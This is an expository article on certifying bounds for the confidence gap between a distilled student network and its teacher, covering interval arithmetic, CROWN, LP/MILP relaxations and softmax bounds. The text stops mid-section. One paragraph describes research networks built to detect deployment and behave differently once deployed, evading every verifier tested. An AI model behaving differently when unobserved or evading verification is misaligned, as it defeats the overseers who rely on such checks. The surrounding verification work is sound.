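# Certified bounds on the confidence gap between a distilled student network and its teacher

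## Teacher, student and the confidence gap to be bounded

Knowledge distillation compresses a large neural network (the teacher) by training a second, usually much smaller network (the student) to imitate its outputs. The student takes less computation to run, which matters in a car or a small medical device, and it tends to outperform a network of the same size trained on labelled data alone. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean gave the technique its standard form in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015).

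A student can match its teacher on every test image, yet differ greatly from it in confidence when each pixel changes by a few grey levels. There are far too many such altered images to rule this out by testing, but a proof can set an upper limit on the difference in confidence for every input in a small region. In *Faithful Knowledge Distillation*, Lamb, Brunel and colleagues (2023) developed a way to compute such limits for distilled image classifiers.

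### Networks, confidences and input balls

A classifier with C classes computes C raw scores, the logits, one for each class. The softmax function turns them into positive numbers that add up to 1:

softmax(z)ᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The softmax output for a class is the network's confidence in that class, and the predicted label is the class with the highest confidence. Logits of (2, 0) and (102, 100) both give confidences of 0.881 and 0.119, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Two networks can therefore have very different logits but identical confidences.

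Conversely, a small change in the logits guarantees a small change in the confidences. Nair (2025), in *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz*, proves that softmax at least halves the distance between logit vectors in every p-norm, so if no logit changes by more than η, no confidence changes by more than η/2. Earlier robustness analyses typically used a constant of 1, measured in the Euclidean norm, which gives a bound twice as large.

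During distillation, engineers usually divide the logits by a temperature T greater than 1 before applying softmax. Trained networks tend to put nearly all their confidence on one class, as *On the Efficacy of Knowledge Distillation* (2019) explains, and softening the distribution reveals what the teacher has learned about the other classes. At T = 4, the logits (2, 0) become (0.5, 0), and the top confidence falls from 0.881 to 0.622. The student trains on these softened outputs, usually along with the true labels. After deployment, the confidences at temperature 1 are the ones that matter.

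The teacher and student are both ReLU networks. Each layer multiplies its input vector by a weight matrix and adds a vector of constants. Between layers, every number a passes through the rectified linear unit, ReLU(a) = max(0, a). Such a network is piecewise linear, meaning its logits are linear functions of the input except where some ReLU switches between off (negative input, output 0) and on (positive input, output equal to input). The teacher and student can differ in shape. On MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits, Lamb and colleagues' teacher has five hidden layers of 30 units and their students have four layers of 20.

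The last thing to define is the region over which the bound should hold. For an input x₀ and a radius ε, the ℓ∞ ball contains every input in which no coordinate differs from x₀ by more than ε. For images, the coordinates are pixel brightnesses, commonly scaled to lie between 0 and 1, so ε = 8/255 lets every pixel independently become brighter or darker by up to 8 of its 255 brightness steps. Around an MNIST digit, which has 784 pixels, the ball is a 784-dimensional cube with 2⁷⁸⁴ corners, too many to check one by one.

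### Why agreement on the test set settles little

Even on ordinary data, a student rarely matches its teacher exactly. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean noted that the small network typically cannot reproduce the teacher's soft outputs. *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (2021) reports that students' predictions can differ a good deal from their teachers' even when the student has the capacity to match the teacher perfectly. The paper separates fidelity, meaning how well the student matches the teacher's predictions, from generalisation, meaning how well it does on unseen data of the same kind. A student can generalise well despite low fidelity. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) measured fidelity for students with the same architecture as the teacher, over several datasets and amounts of training data. In every case, the two networks chose different labels for some test inputs.

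All of this concerns inputs drawn from the data, but Lamb and colleagues examined inputs near them. They took an MNIST image of a 3 that a robustly trained teacher and its conventionally distilled student both classified correctly, with similar and high confidence. They searched the ball of radius 0.1 around that image and found an altered version that the teacher still classified as a 3 but the student classified as an 8. They call this an adversarial disagreement example, meaning that the two networks give the same label at an input x but different labels somewhere in the ball around x.

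Such disagreements also occur with other compression methods. *Finding Deviated Behaviors of the Compressed DNN Models for Image Classifications* (2021) describes a program that repeatedly mutates an image, favouring changes that drive a compressed network's outputs away from the original's, until the two networks assign different labels. The program found, for example, two handwritten 4s that the original network classified correctly and a lower-precision copy misclassified.

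In the same ball around the same 3, Lamb and colleagues found another altered image that both networks labelled as a 3, but with very different confidences. Comparing labels would miss this difference, which matters whenever someone acts on the confidence. Vengertsev and Sherman (2024), in *Confidence Preservation Property in Knowledge Distillation Abstractions*, mention a diagnostic model that should hand a case to a doctor when its confidence is low. Suppose a hospital chose the confidence threshold by studying the teacher and then installed the student. If the student's confidence is 0.95 where the teacher's would have been 0.6, below the threshold, the doctor never sees the case, even though both networks give the same diagnosis.

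### The faithful imitator and the gap δ*

Lamb and colleagues put both kinds of failure under one definition. A function f̂ is an (ε, δ)-faithful imitator of a function f around x₀ if the distance between f(x) and f̂(x) is at most δ for every x in the ball of radius ε around x₀. The definition works with any distance on inputs and any distance on outputs. For classifiers they use ℓ∞ for both, so the output distance is the largest difference in confidence over all classes. Write g_t(x) for the teacher's logits and g_s(x) for the student's. The smallest δ that satisfies the definition is then the confidence gap:

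δ* = max over x in the ball of ‖softmax(g_t(x)) − softmax(g_s(x))‖∞

The gap δ* lies between 0 and 1, and any larger number also satisfies the definition but is less informative. Each ball, with center x₀ and radius ε, has its own δ*. Both networks receive the same x inside the maximum, which bounds that take little computation can easily fail to account for.

Whether the teacher and student assign the same label does not determine the size of the confidence gap. If the teacher's confidences are 0.51 and 0.49 and the student's are 0.49 and 0.51, the labels differ but the gap at that input is only 0.02. If the teacher reports 0.99 for a class and the student 0.55, the labels agree but the gap is 0.44. Work on proving two networks equivalent has mostly used other criteria. *Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks* (Teuber, Kleine Büning and colleagues, 2021)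 covers two of them, that the raw outputs stay within a tolerance of each other and that the top labels match. For a classifier, a tolerance on raw outputs can be needlessly strict, because adding 100 to every logit leaves the confidences unchanged.

A pair of networks small enough to work through by hand makes the later bounds easier to judge. The input is a single number x between −1 and 1, which is the ball of radius 1 around x₀ = 0, and there are two classes. Each network has one hidden layer with two ReLUs:

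- Teacher logits: (1 + ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), 0)
- Student logits: (1 + 0.8·ReLU(x) + 0.8·ReLU(−x), 0)

Since ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) is |x|, the first logit is 1 + |x| for the teacher and 1 + 0.8|x| for the student. The confidences for the two classes add up to 1, so both classes have the same gap and following the first is enough. The gaps in this table come from unrounded confidences.

| x | Teacher logit | Student logit | Teacher confidence | Student confidence | Gap |
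|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.731 | 0.731 | 0 |
| ±0.5 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 0.818 | 0.802 | 0.015 |
| ±1 | 2 | 1.8 | 0.881 | 0.858 | 0.023 |

The gap grows with |x| over this range, so it reaches its maximum, δ*, of about 0.023 at both ends of the interval. The logits differ by 0.2 there, so Nair's constant alone would give a bound of 0.1 on the confidence difference. The actual difference is smaller because softmax flattens out once one class dominates. This student matches its teacher closely for practical purposes, and a good certificate should give a bound near 0.023.

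### A small training loss is an average

Distillation minimises some measure of the distance between teacher and student, so a low final loss suggests that their confidences are close. Vengertsev and Sherman express this idea as an inequality for the language model BERT and its distilled version, TinyBERT.

They define a network's confidence as its largest softmax output and compare the two networks input by input, which is an improvement on comparing summary statistics. On MRPC, one of their tasks, the teacher and the larger of their two students had nearly the same calibration error (a measure of how far confidence departs from accuracy), 2.4 against 2.0, but their confidences on individual sentence pairs differed too much for the student to pass the test. A student passes if σ, the root-mean-square difference in confidence over the N training inputs, is at most 0.05.

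The derivation is short. The training loss L is a weighted sum of two terms: the usual classification loss, with weight α, and the sum over all training inputs of the squared distance between the two logit vectors, with weight 1 − α. Suppose training ends with L ≤ β. The classification loss is never negative, so the sum of squared logit distances is at most β/(1 − α). Softmax stretches distances by at most a constant γ, the inverse of the temperature, so at each input the confidence difference is at most γ times the logit distance. Square, add up, divide by N and take the root:

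σ ≤ γ · √(β / (N(1 − α)))

For TinyBERT's last training stage γ = 1 and α = 0, which leaves σ ≤ √(β/N). (Nair's constant would halve the right-hand side.)

The algebra is correct, but it gives an average over the training inputs, whereas δ* is a maximum over inputs that are mostly unseen. Even on the training set, the maximum can be much larger than the average. The tasks have two classes, so when both networks choose the same label, their top confidences both lie between 0.5 and 1 and can differ by almost 0.5. σ can be 0.05 even if the confidences differ by that much on one training input in a hundred, provided they match on the rest. On the QNLI task, which has 104,743 training examples, that is about a thousand examples. Vengertsev and Sherman leave the difference undefined where the two networks choose different labels, so the test doesn't measure the most worrying disagreements.

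The inequality needs a logit distance, and the distillation loss measures that distance only at the training inputs. Suppose the training set for the example pair consists of the single input x = 0. The student above has a logit distance of zero there, and so does a student with logits (1 − 9·ReLU(x) − 9·ReLU(−x), 0), whose confidence in the first class at x = ±1 is 0.0003 against the teacher's 0.881. Both students have a perfect distillation loss, but the first has a confidence gap of 0.023 and the second a gap of 0.88.

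That student is contrived, but Vengertsev and Sherman's own measurements show a milder version of the same thing. Their six-layer student passed on three of six tasks at first and on the other three after they retuned the training settings. A four-layer student with 14.5 million parameters, against BERT's 109 million, passed on none. On held-out data, σ rose from 0.049 to 0.079 for the six-layer student on QNLI and from 0.039 to 0.093 for the retuned one on CoLA. They say that they do not extend their result to all possible inputs. σ seems useful to watch while tuning a distillation run, but it does not limit the confidence gap on any single input.

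### Limits from below and from above

The standard tool for searching for the worst case is projected gradient descent (PGD), which is really an ascent here. The search starts at some point in the ball, computes the direction in which the confidence difference grows fastest, takes a small step that way, moves any coordinate that has left the ball back to its edge, and repeats. The largest difference found is the attack bound, which Lamb and colleagues call EmpLB.

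An attack bound is the gap at an actual input, which anyone can check by running both networks, so δ* is at least that large, but it may be much larger. On the example pair, a search that stops at x = 0.5 reports 0.015 and misses a third of the gap. A search that starts exactly at x = 0 may find no gap, because common software sets the slope of ReLU at zero to zero, which leaves the search no direction to move in. A random starting point avoids this problem, and in one dimension a fine grid would work even better. In 784 dimensions a fine grid is infeasible, and a search can stop at one of the surface's many local peaks.

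The attack bound also depends on the number of steps. Lamb and colleagues distilled two students from the same teacher by different methods and attacked both on one image from Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. After one step the bounds were 0.1289 and 0.1879, which makes the first student look clearly more faithful. After 50 steps they were 0.1884 and 0.1879, a negligible difference. A user who stopped after one step would have put the first student's gap about a third too low, with no warning of the error.

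A guarantee needs a number on the other side, one that δ* cannot exceed. This is the certified bound, FaithUB in the 2023 paper, and the property that makes it worth having is soundness. Isac, Zohar and colleagues (2023), in *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem*, call a verification algorithm sound if its answers are always correct, and complete if it terminates on every query. Carried over to a numerical limit, soundness means that the certified bound is never below δ*, for any networks and any ball. The two kinds of limit then enclose the gap:

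attack bound ≤ δ* ≤ certified bound

A bound of 1 is sound for every pair of classifiers but vacuous, because confidences cannot differ by more than 1. The hard part is lowering the bound while keeping it sound. δ* is known for practical purposes when the attack bound and the certified bound nearly meet. If they are far apart, either the search has missed a larger gap or the proof is too pessimistic, and the two bounds alone are not enough to determine which.

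Strictly speaking, a certified bound on δ* is proved only for idealised networks that compute with exact real numbers. A computer rounds those numbers, and the order of its operations can vary with the hardware. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built networks that detect such features of their environment and behave differently once deployed. These networks fooled every verifier they tested. Because the networks were deliberately designed to do this, the result is weak evidence that rounding would invalidate the certificate of an honestly distilled student.

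### Why not compute the gap exactly

The example pair needed a table of only three rows. For larger networks, the obstacle is the number of possible combinations of ReLU states. Once the state of every ReLU in both networks is fixed, the logits are linear functions of the input, and a linear program can find the largest logit difference compatible with those states. But n ReLUs that can each be on or off within the ball allow up to 2ⁿ combinations. Lamb and colleagues' MNIST teacher and student have 230 ReLUs between them, and 2²³⁰ is about 10⁶⁹. This count is a worst case, because many ReLUs never switch in a small ball and a good solver rules out most of the remaining combinations without checking each one. Still, in 2021 Teuber and colleagues described the earlier exact method for networks of different structure as working well on "small instances", and their example was a pair of digit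 classifiers with 84 ReLUs in total.

No algorithm is likely to compare two networks quickly in every case. Teuber and colleagues proved that deciding whether some input makes the raw outputs of two ReLU networks differ by at least a given amount is NP-complete, for every p-norm. Proving that no such input exists is therefore coNP-complete. One bad input is enough to refute a claim of closeness, but no known form of proof of closeness is always short. Teuber and colleagues start from the problem of whether a single network can satisfy given linear constraints on its inputs and outputs, which was already known to be hard. They take that network as the first of the pair and build the second from a copy of it plus extra units that encode the constraints, so that the outputs differ by at least the given amount exactly when the constraints can be met. A method that could quickly compare any two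 networks could thus also verify single networks quickly.

The simplest version of the question is whether two networks compute exactly the same function, and its difficulty depends on their depth. According to *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (2025), the problem can be solved in polynomial time for networks with one hidden layer but is coNP-complete for any fixed number of hidden layers from two up.

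These results are about logits and labels. Softmax adds a different difficulty because its exponential function means the problem is no longer piecewise linear. Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024) show in *Revisiting Differential Verification* that checking for equal top labels is coNP-complete. When they restrict the check to inputs on which the first network's softmax confidence exceeds a threshold, they can still prove that it is coNP-hard, but their argument that it is in coNP no longer works.

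Isac and colleagues go further for networks whose activation functions include sigmoids, the two-class form of softmax. They show that whether an algorithm can always decide exact questions about such networks is equivalent to a still-open problem that Alfred Tarski posed in the 1950s about the arithmetic of real numbers with exponentials. Exact questions about a two-class confidence gap are of this type, because the gap is the difference of two sigmoids applied to ReLU networks. They are a rather special case, though, and may well be easier than the general one.

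With a fixed error tolerance, the question for a single network is NP-complete again, which removes the foundational puzzle but not the exponential worst case. Certified bounds avoid both problems by giving up exactness while remaining sound. They replace each ReLU that can switch, and then the softmax, with simpler functions that provably bound them in the direction soundness requires.

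## Bounding the logits by relaxing the ReLU activations

A certified bound on the confidence gap starts with a range for every logit, computed separately for the teacher and the student. The range must contain every value the logit takes for inputs in the ball, and it should be as narrow as computing time allows. Only the ReLUs make this range hard to compute, because everything else between the input and the logits is linear.

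### Interval arithmetic

The method that requires the least computation finds a range for each number in the network, layer by layer. The input to a ReLU is z = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b, where the hᵢ are the outputs of the previous layer. If each hᵢ has a known range, the smallest possible z comes from using the lowest hᵢ where the weight is positive and the highest hᵢ where it is negative. Swapping the lowest and highest values gives the largest possible z. Because ReLU is nondecreasing, it turns an input range [l, u] into the output range [ReLU(l), ReLU(u)], which is then used to compute the ranges in the next layer.

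In the example pair, x lies between −1 and 1. The two hidden ReLUs receive x and −x, so both have the input range [−1, 1] and the output range [0, 1]. The teacher's first logit is 1 plus the two outputs, which gives [1, 3]. The student multiplies each output by 0.8, which gives [1, 2.6]. (The second logit is always 0.)

Both ranges are sound but too wide, since the true ones are [1, 2] and [1, 1.8]. For the teacher's logit to reach 3, ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) would both have to equal 1, so x would have to be 1 and −1 at the same time. Interval arithmetic can't rule this out because it stores only a range for each neuron, with no information about how neurons vary together.

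This excess compounds with depth. If every hᵢ can move by r either way, the computed range for z extends r·Σ|wᵢ| either way. With 30 inputs and weights of average size 0.2, that is a factor of 6, and five such layers can widen a range almost 8,000 times. Interval arithmetic adds up the absolute values of the weights, so it doesn't account for how positive and negative weights partly cancel in the real network when the hᵢ move together.

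### The triangle around an unstable ReLU

A linear relaxation does better because it bounds a ReLU's output by linear functions of its input instead of by two constants. Many ReLUs don't need relaxing at all. If l ≥ 0, the ReLU is on everywhere in the ball and its output is exactly z. If u ≤ 0, it is off and its output is exactly 0. Only an unstable ReLU, with l < 0 < u, needs an approximation:

- upper line: h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)
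- lower lines: h ≥ 0 and h ≥ z

The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph, (l, 0) and (u, u). The three lines enclose a triangle whose third corner is the kink at (0, 0). The triangle is the smallest convex region that contains the graph, so no other linear bounds on a single ReLU can be tighter over that input range.

The upper line is furthest from the ReLU at the kink. To the left of 0 the line rises while the ReLU stays flat. To the right the ReLU rises with slope 1 and the line with the smaller slope u/(u − l), so the distance shrinks again. At z = 0 the line's height is

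largest vertical error = −lu/(u − l)

The error is 0.5 for the range [−1, 1] but only 0.095 for [−0.1, 1.9], which is just as wide. Relaxing a ReLU therefore adds little error when its input range extends only slightly past zero on one side.

A larger ball worsens these errors because it makes more ReLUs unstable and increases the error of those already unstable. Suppose a neuron in the first hidden layer has ReLU input z, which equals c at the center of the ball. Over the ball, z ranges from c − r to c + r, where r = ε·Σ|wᵢ|. The ReLU is stable and has no error until r exceeds |c|. After that, the error is (r² − c²)/(2r), which grows with r. With c = 0.5, the error is 0 at r = 0.4, 0.09 at r = 0.6 and 0.375 at r = 1.

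The bounds loosen further with depth, because relaxation errors in one layer widen the computed input ranges in the next. Some ReLUs there then appear unstable even though no input in the ball would switch them, and the triangles for the truly unstable ones are larger than necessary.

### CROWN: substituting back to the input

The triangles are most useful if the bounds track how each neuron depends on the input. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) introduced CROWN, a method that does this without an optimisation solver.

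CROWN uses the upper line of the triangle but only one lower line per neuron, h ≥ αz, which is sound for any slope α between 0 and 1. Zhang and colleagues choose α = 1 if u ≥ |l| and α = 0 otherwise, which minimises the area between the line and the ReLU. That area is αl²/2 + (1 − α)u²/2, a weighted average of l²/2 and u²/2, so either α = 0 or α = 1 always minimises it.

To find an upper bound on a logit, CROWN works backwards from the output. The logit is a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's outputs. CROWN replaces each output that has a positive weight with its upper line, and each output that has a negative weight with its lower line. This leaves a linear function of that layer's ReLU inputs, which are themselves weighted sums of the outputs one layer earlier. After collecting the coefficients, CROWN repeats the step until only the network's input is left:

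logit ≤ A·x + c for every x in the ball

The right-hand side is largest when every coordinate moves by ε in the direction of its coefficient's sign, so the logit is at most A·x₀ + c + ε·Σ|Aᵢ|. A lower bound works the same way with the upper and lower lines exchanged.

In the example pair, both ReLUs have l = −1 and u = 1, so the upper lines are

ReLU(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2 and ReLU(−x) ≤ (−x + 1)/2

The upper lines add up to 1 because the x terms cancel. The teacher's first logit is therefore at most 2 and the student's at most 1.8. For the lower bound, u = |l|, so the rule gives α = 1 for both neurons. The lower lines x and −x add up to 0, so both logits are at least 1. The ranges [1, 2] and [1, 1.8] are exact, even though each ReLU on its own has an error of up to 0.5. Interval arithmetic cannot use this cancellation because it takes the extreme at every neuron, whereas CROWN takes it once, at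 the input.

CROWN needs l and u for every neuron before it can draw the lines. It gets them by treating each neuron in turn as if it were an output, starting with the first layer. For m layers of n neurons, this takes on the order of m²n³ operations. That is much more than interval arithmetic needs but still polynomial, and most of the work is matrix multiplication, which graphics processors (GPUs) do quickly.

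CROWN isn't always tighter than interval arithmetic, though. If we move the ball in the example so that x lies between −1 and 0.5, the area rule gives α = 0 for ReLU(x) and α = 1 for ReLU(−x). The teacher's lower bound is then 1 − x, which falls to 0.5 at x = 0.5. The true minimum is 1, which interval arithmetic finds. Both bounds are sound, so an implementation can compute both and keep the tighter one.

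Zhang and colleagues compared their choice of slope with Fast-Lin, an earlier method that makes the lower line parallel to the upper one. For each test image, they computed the largest radius at which the bounds prove that the label cannot change to another randomly chosen class. On a seven-layer CIFAR-10 network (small colour photographs in ten classes) with 1,024 neurons per layer, the average ℓ∞ radius was 0.00134 with Fast-Lin and 0.00169 with their method, an increase of 26%. The time per image rose from 9 to 17 seconds on one processor core.

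If the pixel values span a range of 1, as is usual, a radius of 0.00169 is less than half of one brightness step. On MNIST, the average certified radius was 0.0258 for a network with three layers of 1,024 neurons and 0.0100 for one with four. A drop is expected because the triangles grow with depth, but some of it may occur because the deeper network is actually less robust.

The same backward pass can bound any weighted sum of logits. Zhang and colleagues note that subtracting two rows of the last weight matrix gives a bound on the difference between two logits that is tighter than the one obtained by subtracting their separate ranges. This is useful for bounding confidences because softmax depends only on the differences between logits.

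### Optimised slopes and the linear program

The example pair is too easy to separate the stronger methods, so take another logit on the same interval from −1 to 1:

f(x) = ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 0.5)

The function is 0 up to x = 0, rises to its maximum of 0.5 at x = 0.5 and falls back to 0 at x = 1. Interval arithmetic gives an upper bound of 1. CROWN gives the same bound because the second ReLU has the input range [−1.5, 0.5], so the area rule sets its lower line to 0. This leaves only the upper line of the first ReLU, (x + 1)/2, which equals 1 at x = 1.

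A different slope would have been better. With a general α, the upper bound is

f(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2 − 2α(x − 0.5) = (0.5 − 2α)x + 0.5 + α

The maximum of this over the interval is |0.5 − 2α| + 0.5 + α, which is 1 at α = 0, falls to 0.75 at α = 0.25 and then rises to 3 at α = 1. The final bound depends on how the lines combine, so keeping the area between each line and the ReLU small is only a rule of thumb, though a reasonable one.

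α-CROWN searches for good slopes by gradient methods, as in training a network, but it adjusts the slopes and keeps the weights fixed. Every slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so the search can stop at any time. α-CROWN is part of the verifier α,β-CROWN, which its developers describe in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). The verifier optimises the bounds on earlier layers along with those on the final layer, which can shrink the triangles as well as tilt the lower lines.

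The alternative is to keep both lower lines and use a linear-programming solver on all the triangles together. The linear program (LP) has a variable for each coordinate of x and for the input z and output h of each ReLU. Its constraints are that x lies in the ball, that each z equals the network's weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, and that each pair (z, h) lies in its triangle. The solver then maximises or minimises one logit. For f, the first output can be at most (x + 1)/2 and the second must be at least max(0, x − 0.5), so the LP gives an upper bound of 0.75, reached at x = 0.5.

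The best slope also gave 0.75 because, by linear-programming duality, the best choice of CROWN slopes gives the same bound as the LP when both use the same ranges [l, u]. If α-CROWN also improves those ranges, it can give a tighter bound than an LP that keeps the old ones. The LP solver finds the optimum without any tuning, but in Zhang and colleagues' tests on small networks, solving an LP for each neuron took orders of magnitude longer than CROWN.

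### Exact logit ranges and branch and bound

The remaining error in the bound on f comes from the triangle. At x = 0.5 the first ReLU outputs 0.5, but its triangle allows 0.75. Removing this error requires a formulation in which each ReLU is either on or off.

Mixed-integer linear programming (MILP) does this with one extra variable s per unstable ReLU, which must be 0 or 1:

- h ≥ 0 and h ≥ z
- h ≤ u·s
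- h ≤ z − l(1 − s)

If s = 1, the last constraint becomes h ≤ z. With h ≥ z this forces h = z, and since h ≥ 0, z cannot be negative. If s = 0, the middle constraint forces h = 0, and h ≥ z then means z cannot be positive. These are exactly the two branches of the ReLU, so the optimum is the true extreme of the logit, up to the solver's numerical tolerance.

If s may be any number between 0 and 1, the constraints on h give the triangle relaxation again. The two upper limits on h meet at s = (z − l)/(u − l), where both equal u(z − l)/(u − l), the triangle's upper line. The LP over all triangles is therefore the MILP without the requirement that each s be 0 or 1. MILP solvers start from this LP and tighten it as they search. If time runs out, the bound proven so far is still sound, though it may not be exact. The best solution found so far cannot serve as an upper bound on a logit's maximum,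 because it gives a value the logit attains, which may be below the true maximum.

The search, called branch and bound, picks an unstable ReLU and splits the problem into a case with z ≤ 0, where the output is 0, and a case with z ≥ 0, where the output is z. Neither case needs the triangle relaxation for that neuron. The method bounds both cases, and the larger of the two upper bounds holds for the whole ball. If that bound is too loose, the method splits the case with the larger bound further.

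Splitting once on the first ReLU is enough to find the exact maximum of f. If x ≤ 0, both ReLUs output 0, so f is 0. If x ≥ 0, the first ReLU outputs x, and the second has inputs in [−0.5, 0.5]. With a lower slope of 0.5, the upper bound is x − (x − 0.5) = 0.5 for every x in this case. The maximum over both cases is therefore 0.5, even though the second ReLU is still unstable when x ≥ 0.

Branch and bound still takes exponential time in the worst case, but it works well in practice when good bounds settle most cases early. α,β-CROWN uses bound propagation instead of an LP solver for each case, so it can process many cases quickly on a GPU. The β in its name is a multiplier it uses to handle splits. In the case z ≥ 0, adding βz to the logit with any β ≥ 0 cannot lower it, so an upper bound on the sum is also an upper bound on the logit. Choosing β well lets the bound account for the restriction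 z ≥ 0 without a separate solver.

The α,β-CROWN team also uses cutting planes, which are extra linear inequalities that every true solution satisfies but some points in the relaxation violate. If h₁ and h₂ are the outputs of the two ReLUs in f, then h₁ ≤ 0.5 + h₂ for every x. Adding this inequality to the LP gives h₁ − 2h₂ ≤ 0.5 − h₂ ≤ 0.5, so the bound becomes exact without a split. The triangle relaxation cannot express this inequality because it constrains each ReLU separately.

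The table sets the methods side by side, for networks with m layers of n neurons.

| Method | First logits of the example pair | Upper bound on f (true maximum 0.5) | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | [1, 3] and [1, 2.6] | 1 | About two forward passes |
| CROWN | [1, 2] and [1, 1.8] | 1 | Order m²n³ |
| CROWN with optimised slopes | [1, 2] and [1, 1.8] | 0.75 | A backward substitution for each search step |
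| LP over all triangles | [1, 2] and [1, 1.8] | 0.75 | One linear program per bound |
| MILP, or branch and bound run to the end | [1, 2] and [1, 1.8] | 0.5 | Exponential in the worst case |

### Convolution and max-pooling

Image classifiers usually contain convolutional layers, in which each neuron computes a weighted sum over a small patch of the image, with the same weights for every patch. A convolution is a linear operation, so all the methods above treat it like any other linear layer.

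Max-pooling, which divides the neurons of a layer into small windows and keeps the largest value in each, is not linear. Lamb and colleagues bound it with interval arithmetic. The lower limit of the output is the largest lower limit in the window, and the upper limit is the largest upper limit. This is sound and takes almost no time, but it discards the connection between the pooled value and the input. Their CIFAR-10 networks pool directly after the first convolution and its ReLUs. If the later layers receive only these limits, the relaxed problem lets every pooled value vary independently, and no linear bound can be expressed in terms of the pixels.

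A tighter option is to write the maximum using ReLUs, since max(a, b) = b + ReLU(a − b). The maximum over a window of four values then takes three ReLUs, and each can have its own triangle relaxation. However, this increases the number of unstable ReLUs.

### How large a network can verifiers handle?

In the yearly VNN-COMP competition, research teams run their verifiers on shared problems, with equal-cost hardware and fixed time limits. According to Kaulen and colleagues' report on the 2025 round, the best tools are converging on linear bound propagation on GPUs inside branch and bound. α,β-CROWN won that round. Its developers still use MILP for smaller networks, with input ranges from α-CROWN.

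The larger networks in the 2025 round included two image classifiers with 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters, trained on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. Verifiers had 100 seconds per image to prove that no input in a ball around it changes the label, or to find one that does. Of 200 such problems, α,β-CROWN proved 100, found counterexamples for 29 and left 71 undecided. The problems are harder than average because the α,β-CROWN team, which proposed them, had removed images that plain CROWN can verify. But the networks were trained using CROWN bounds, which makes them easier to verify than ordinary networks of that size.

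Fully connected networks can be hard to verify even when they are much smaller. Another set of problems used networks with seven layers of 250 ReLUs and deliberately short time limits. α,β-CROWN proved 22 of the 180 properties, refuted 131 and left 27 undecided. VNN-COMP scheduled its next round for July 2026, so these figures may already have improved.

They should also be discounted somewhat when the goal is to bound the confidence gap. A competition problem is a yes/no question, and a loose bound often settles it. If the correct class leads by a wide margin, a computed margin half the size of the true one still proves that it wins. But any looseness in a logit range carries over in full to the bound on the gap. A verifier can narrow the range by answering a series of yes/no questions, such as whether a logit can exceed 4, though these get harder as the threshold approaches the true extreme.

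Even so, Lamb and colleagues' networks are small by this standard. The layer sizes they list give about 31,000 parameters for the CIFAR-10 teacher, roughly a hundredth as many as the competition's CIFAR-100 networks have. Teacher and student together have 328 ReLUs on Fashion-MNIST and about 3,950 on CIFAR-10. Today's verifiers could probably find tighter logit ranges for the CIFAR-10 pair than an LP over the triangles does, but someone would have to run them to learn how much tighter.

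### What the 2023 paper solved

*Faithful Knowledge Distillation* does not make quite clear which of these methods produced its certified bounds. It describes relaxing the activation functions at each layer with linear lower and upper bounds, and takes the ReLU relaxations from Zhang and colleagues and from earlier work by Ehlers (2017). That sounds like the LP over all triangles. But Lamb and colleagues also write that for small enough networks "using a MILP solver directly" gives tighter bounds than CROWN in reasonable time, and they name the commercial solver Gurobi. Later they describe the certified bounds as computed "using linear relaxations as a MILP", but when discussing limitations they refer to LP methods, which they again call tighter than CROWN.

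Gurobi solves both linear and mixed-integer programs, so naming it doesn't show which kind was used. Based on this wording alone, the LP reading seems more likely to me than the exact one.

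## Bounding the confidences by relaxing the softmax

With a range for every logit, the next task is to find a range for every confidence. The softmax formula makes this look awkward, because the logit of class i appears in both the numerator and the denominator. Dividing both by exp(zᵢ) leaves only differences between logits:

softmax(z)ᵢ = 1 / (1 + Σⱼ≠ᵢ exp(zⱼ − zᵢ))

If any other class gains on class i, the sum grows and the confidence in class i falls.

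### Confidence ranges from logit differences

Suppose each difference zⱼ − zᵢ stays between aⱼ and bⱼ throughout the ball. The confidence cannot be lower than it would be with every difference at its largest, or higher than with every difference at its smallest, so

1 / (1 + Σⱼ≠ᵢ exp(bⱼ)) ≤ softmax(z)ᵢ ≤ 1 / (1 + Σⱼ≠ᵢ exp(aⱼ))

Lamb and colleagues apply these bounds to the teacher and the student in turn. If each logit zⱼ lies between lⱼ and uⱼ, then the difference zⱼ − zᵢ lies between aⱼ = lⱼ − uᵢ and bⱼ = uⱼ − lᵢ. Wei, Wu and colleagues (2023) report in *Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification* that Bitterwolf and colleagues had already used the upper bound in 2020 to certify detectors of inputs unlike the training data.

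Both bounds are exact if each logit can take any value in its range independently of the others. When zᵢ equals lᵢ and every other logit equals its uⱼ, all the differences equal their bⱼ at the same time, so the confidence equals the lower bound. Similarly, the confidence equals the upper bound when zᵢ equals uᵢ and every other logit equals its lⱼ.

This step evaluates a decreasing function at the ends of its input range, much as interval arithmetic does with the increasing ReLU, and keeps the exponentials exact. It gives two numbers per class that no longer depend on x. The step is not linear, although Lamb and colleagues describe their method as a linear formulation.

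In the example pair, the second logit is always 0, so z₂ − z₁ is just minus the first logit. CROWN gave the first logit the range [1, 2] for the teacher and [1, 1.8] for the student. The confidences in the first class are therefore

- teacher: from 1/(1 + e⁻¹) to 1/(1 + e⁻²), which is [0.731, 0.881]
- student: from 1/(1 + e⁻¹) to 1/(1 + e⁻¹·⁸), which is [0.731, 0.858]

Both ranges are exact because each network has its lowest confidence at x = 0 and its highest at x = ±1. The wider logit ranges from interval arithmetic, [1, 3] for the teacher and [1, 2.6] for the student, would raise the upper limits on confidence to 0.953 and 0.931. Raising the upper limit of the teacher's logit by 1 raises the upper limit of its confidence by only 0.072.

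### What the box loses

Logits rarely vary independently, because the last layer computes all of them from the same hidden units. Take a network with two logits and x between −1 and 1:

z₁ = 2 + x and z₂ = x

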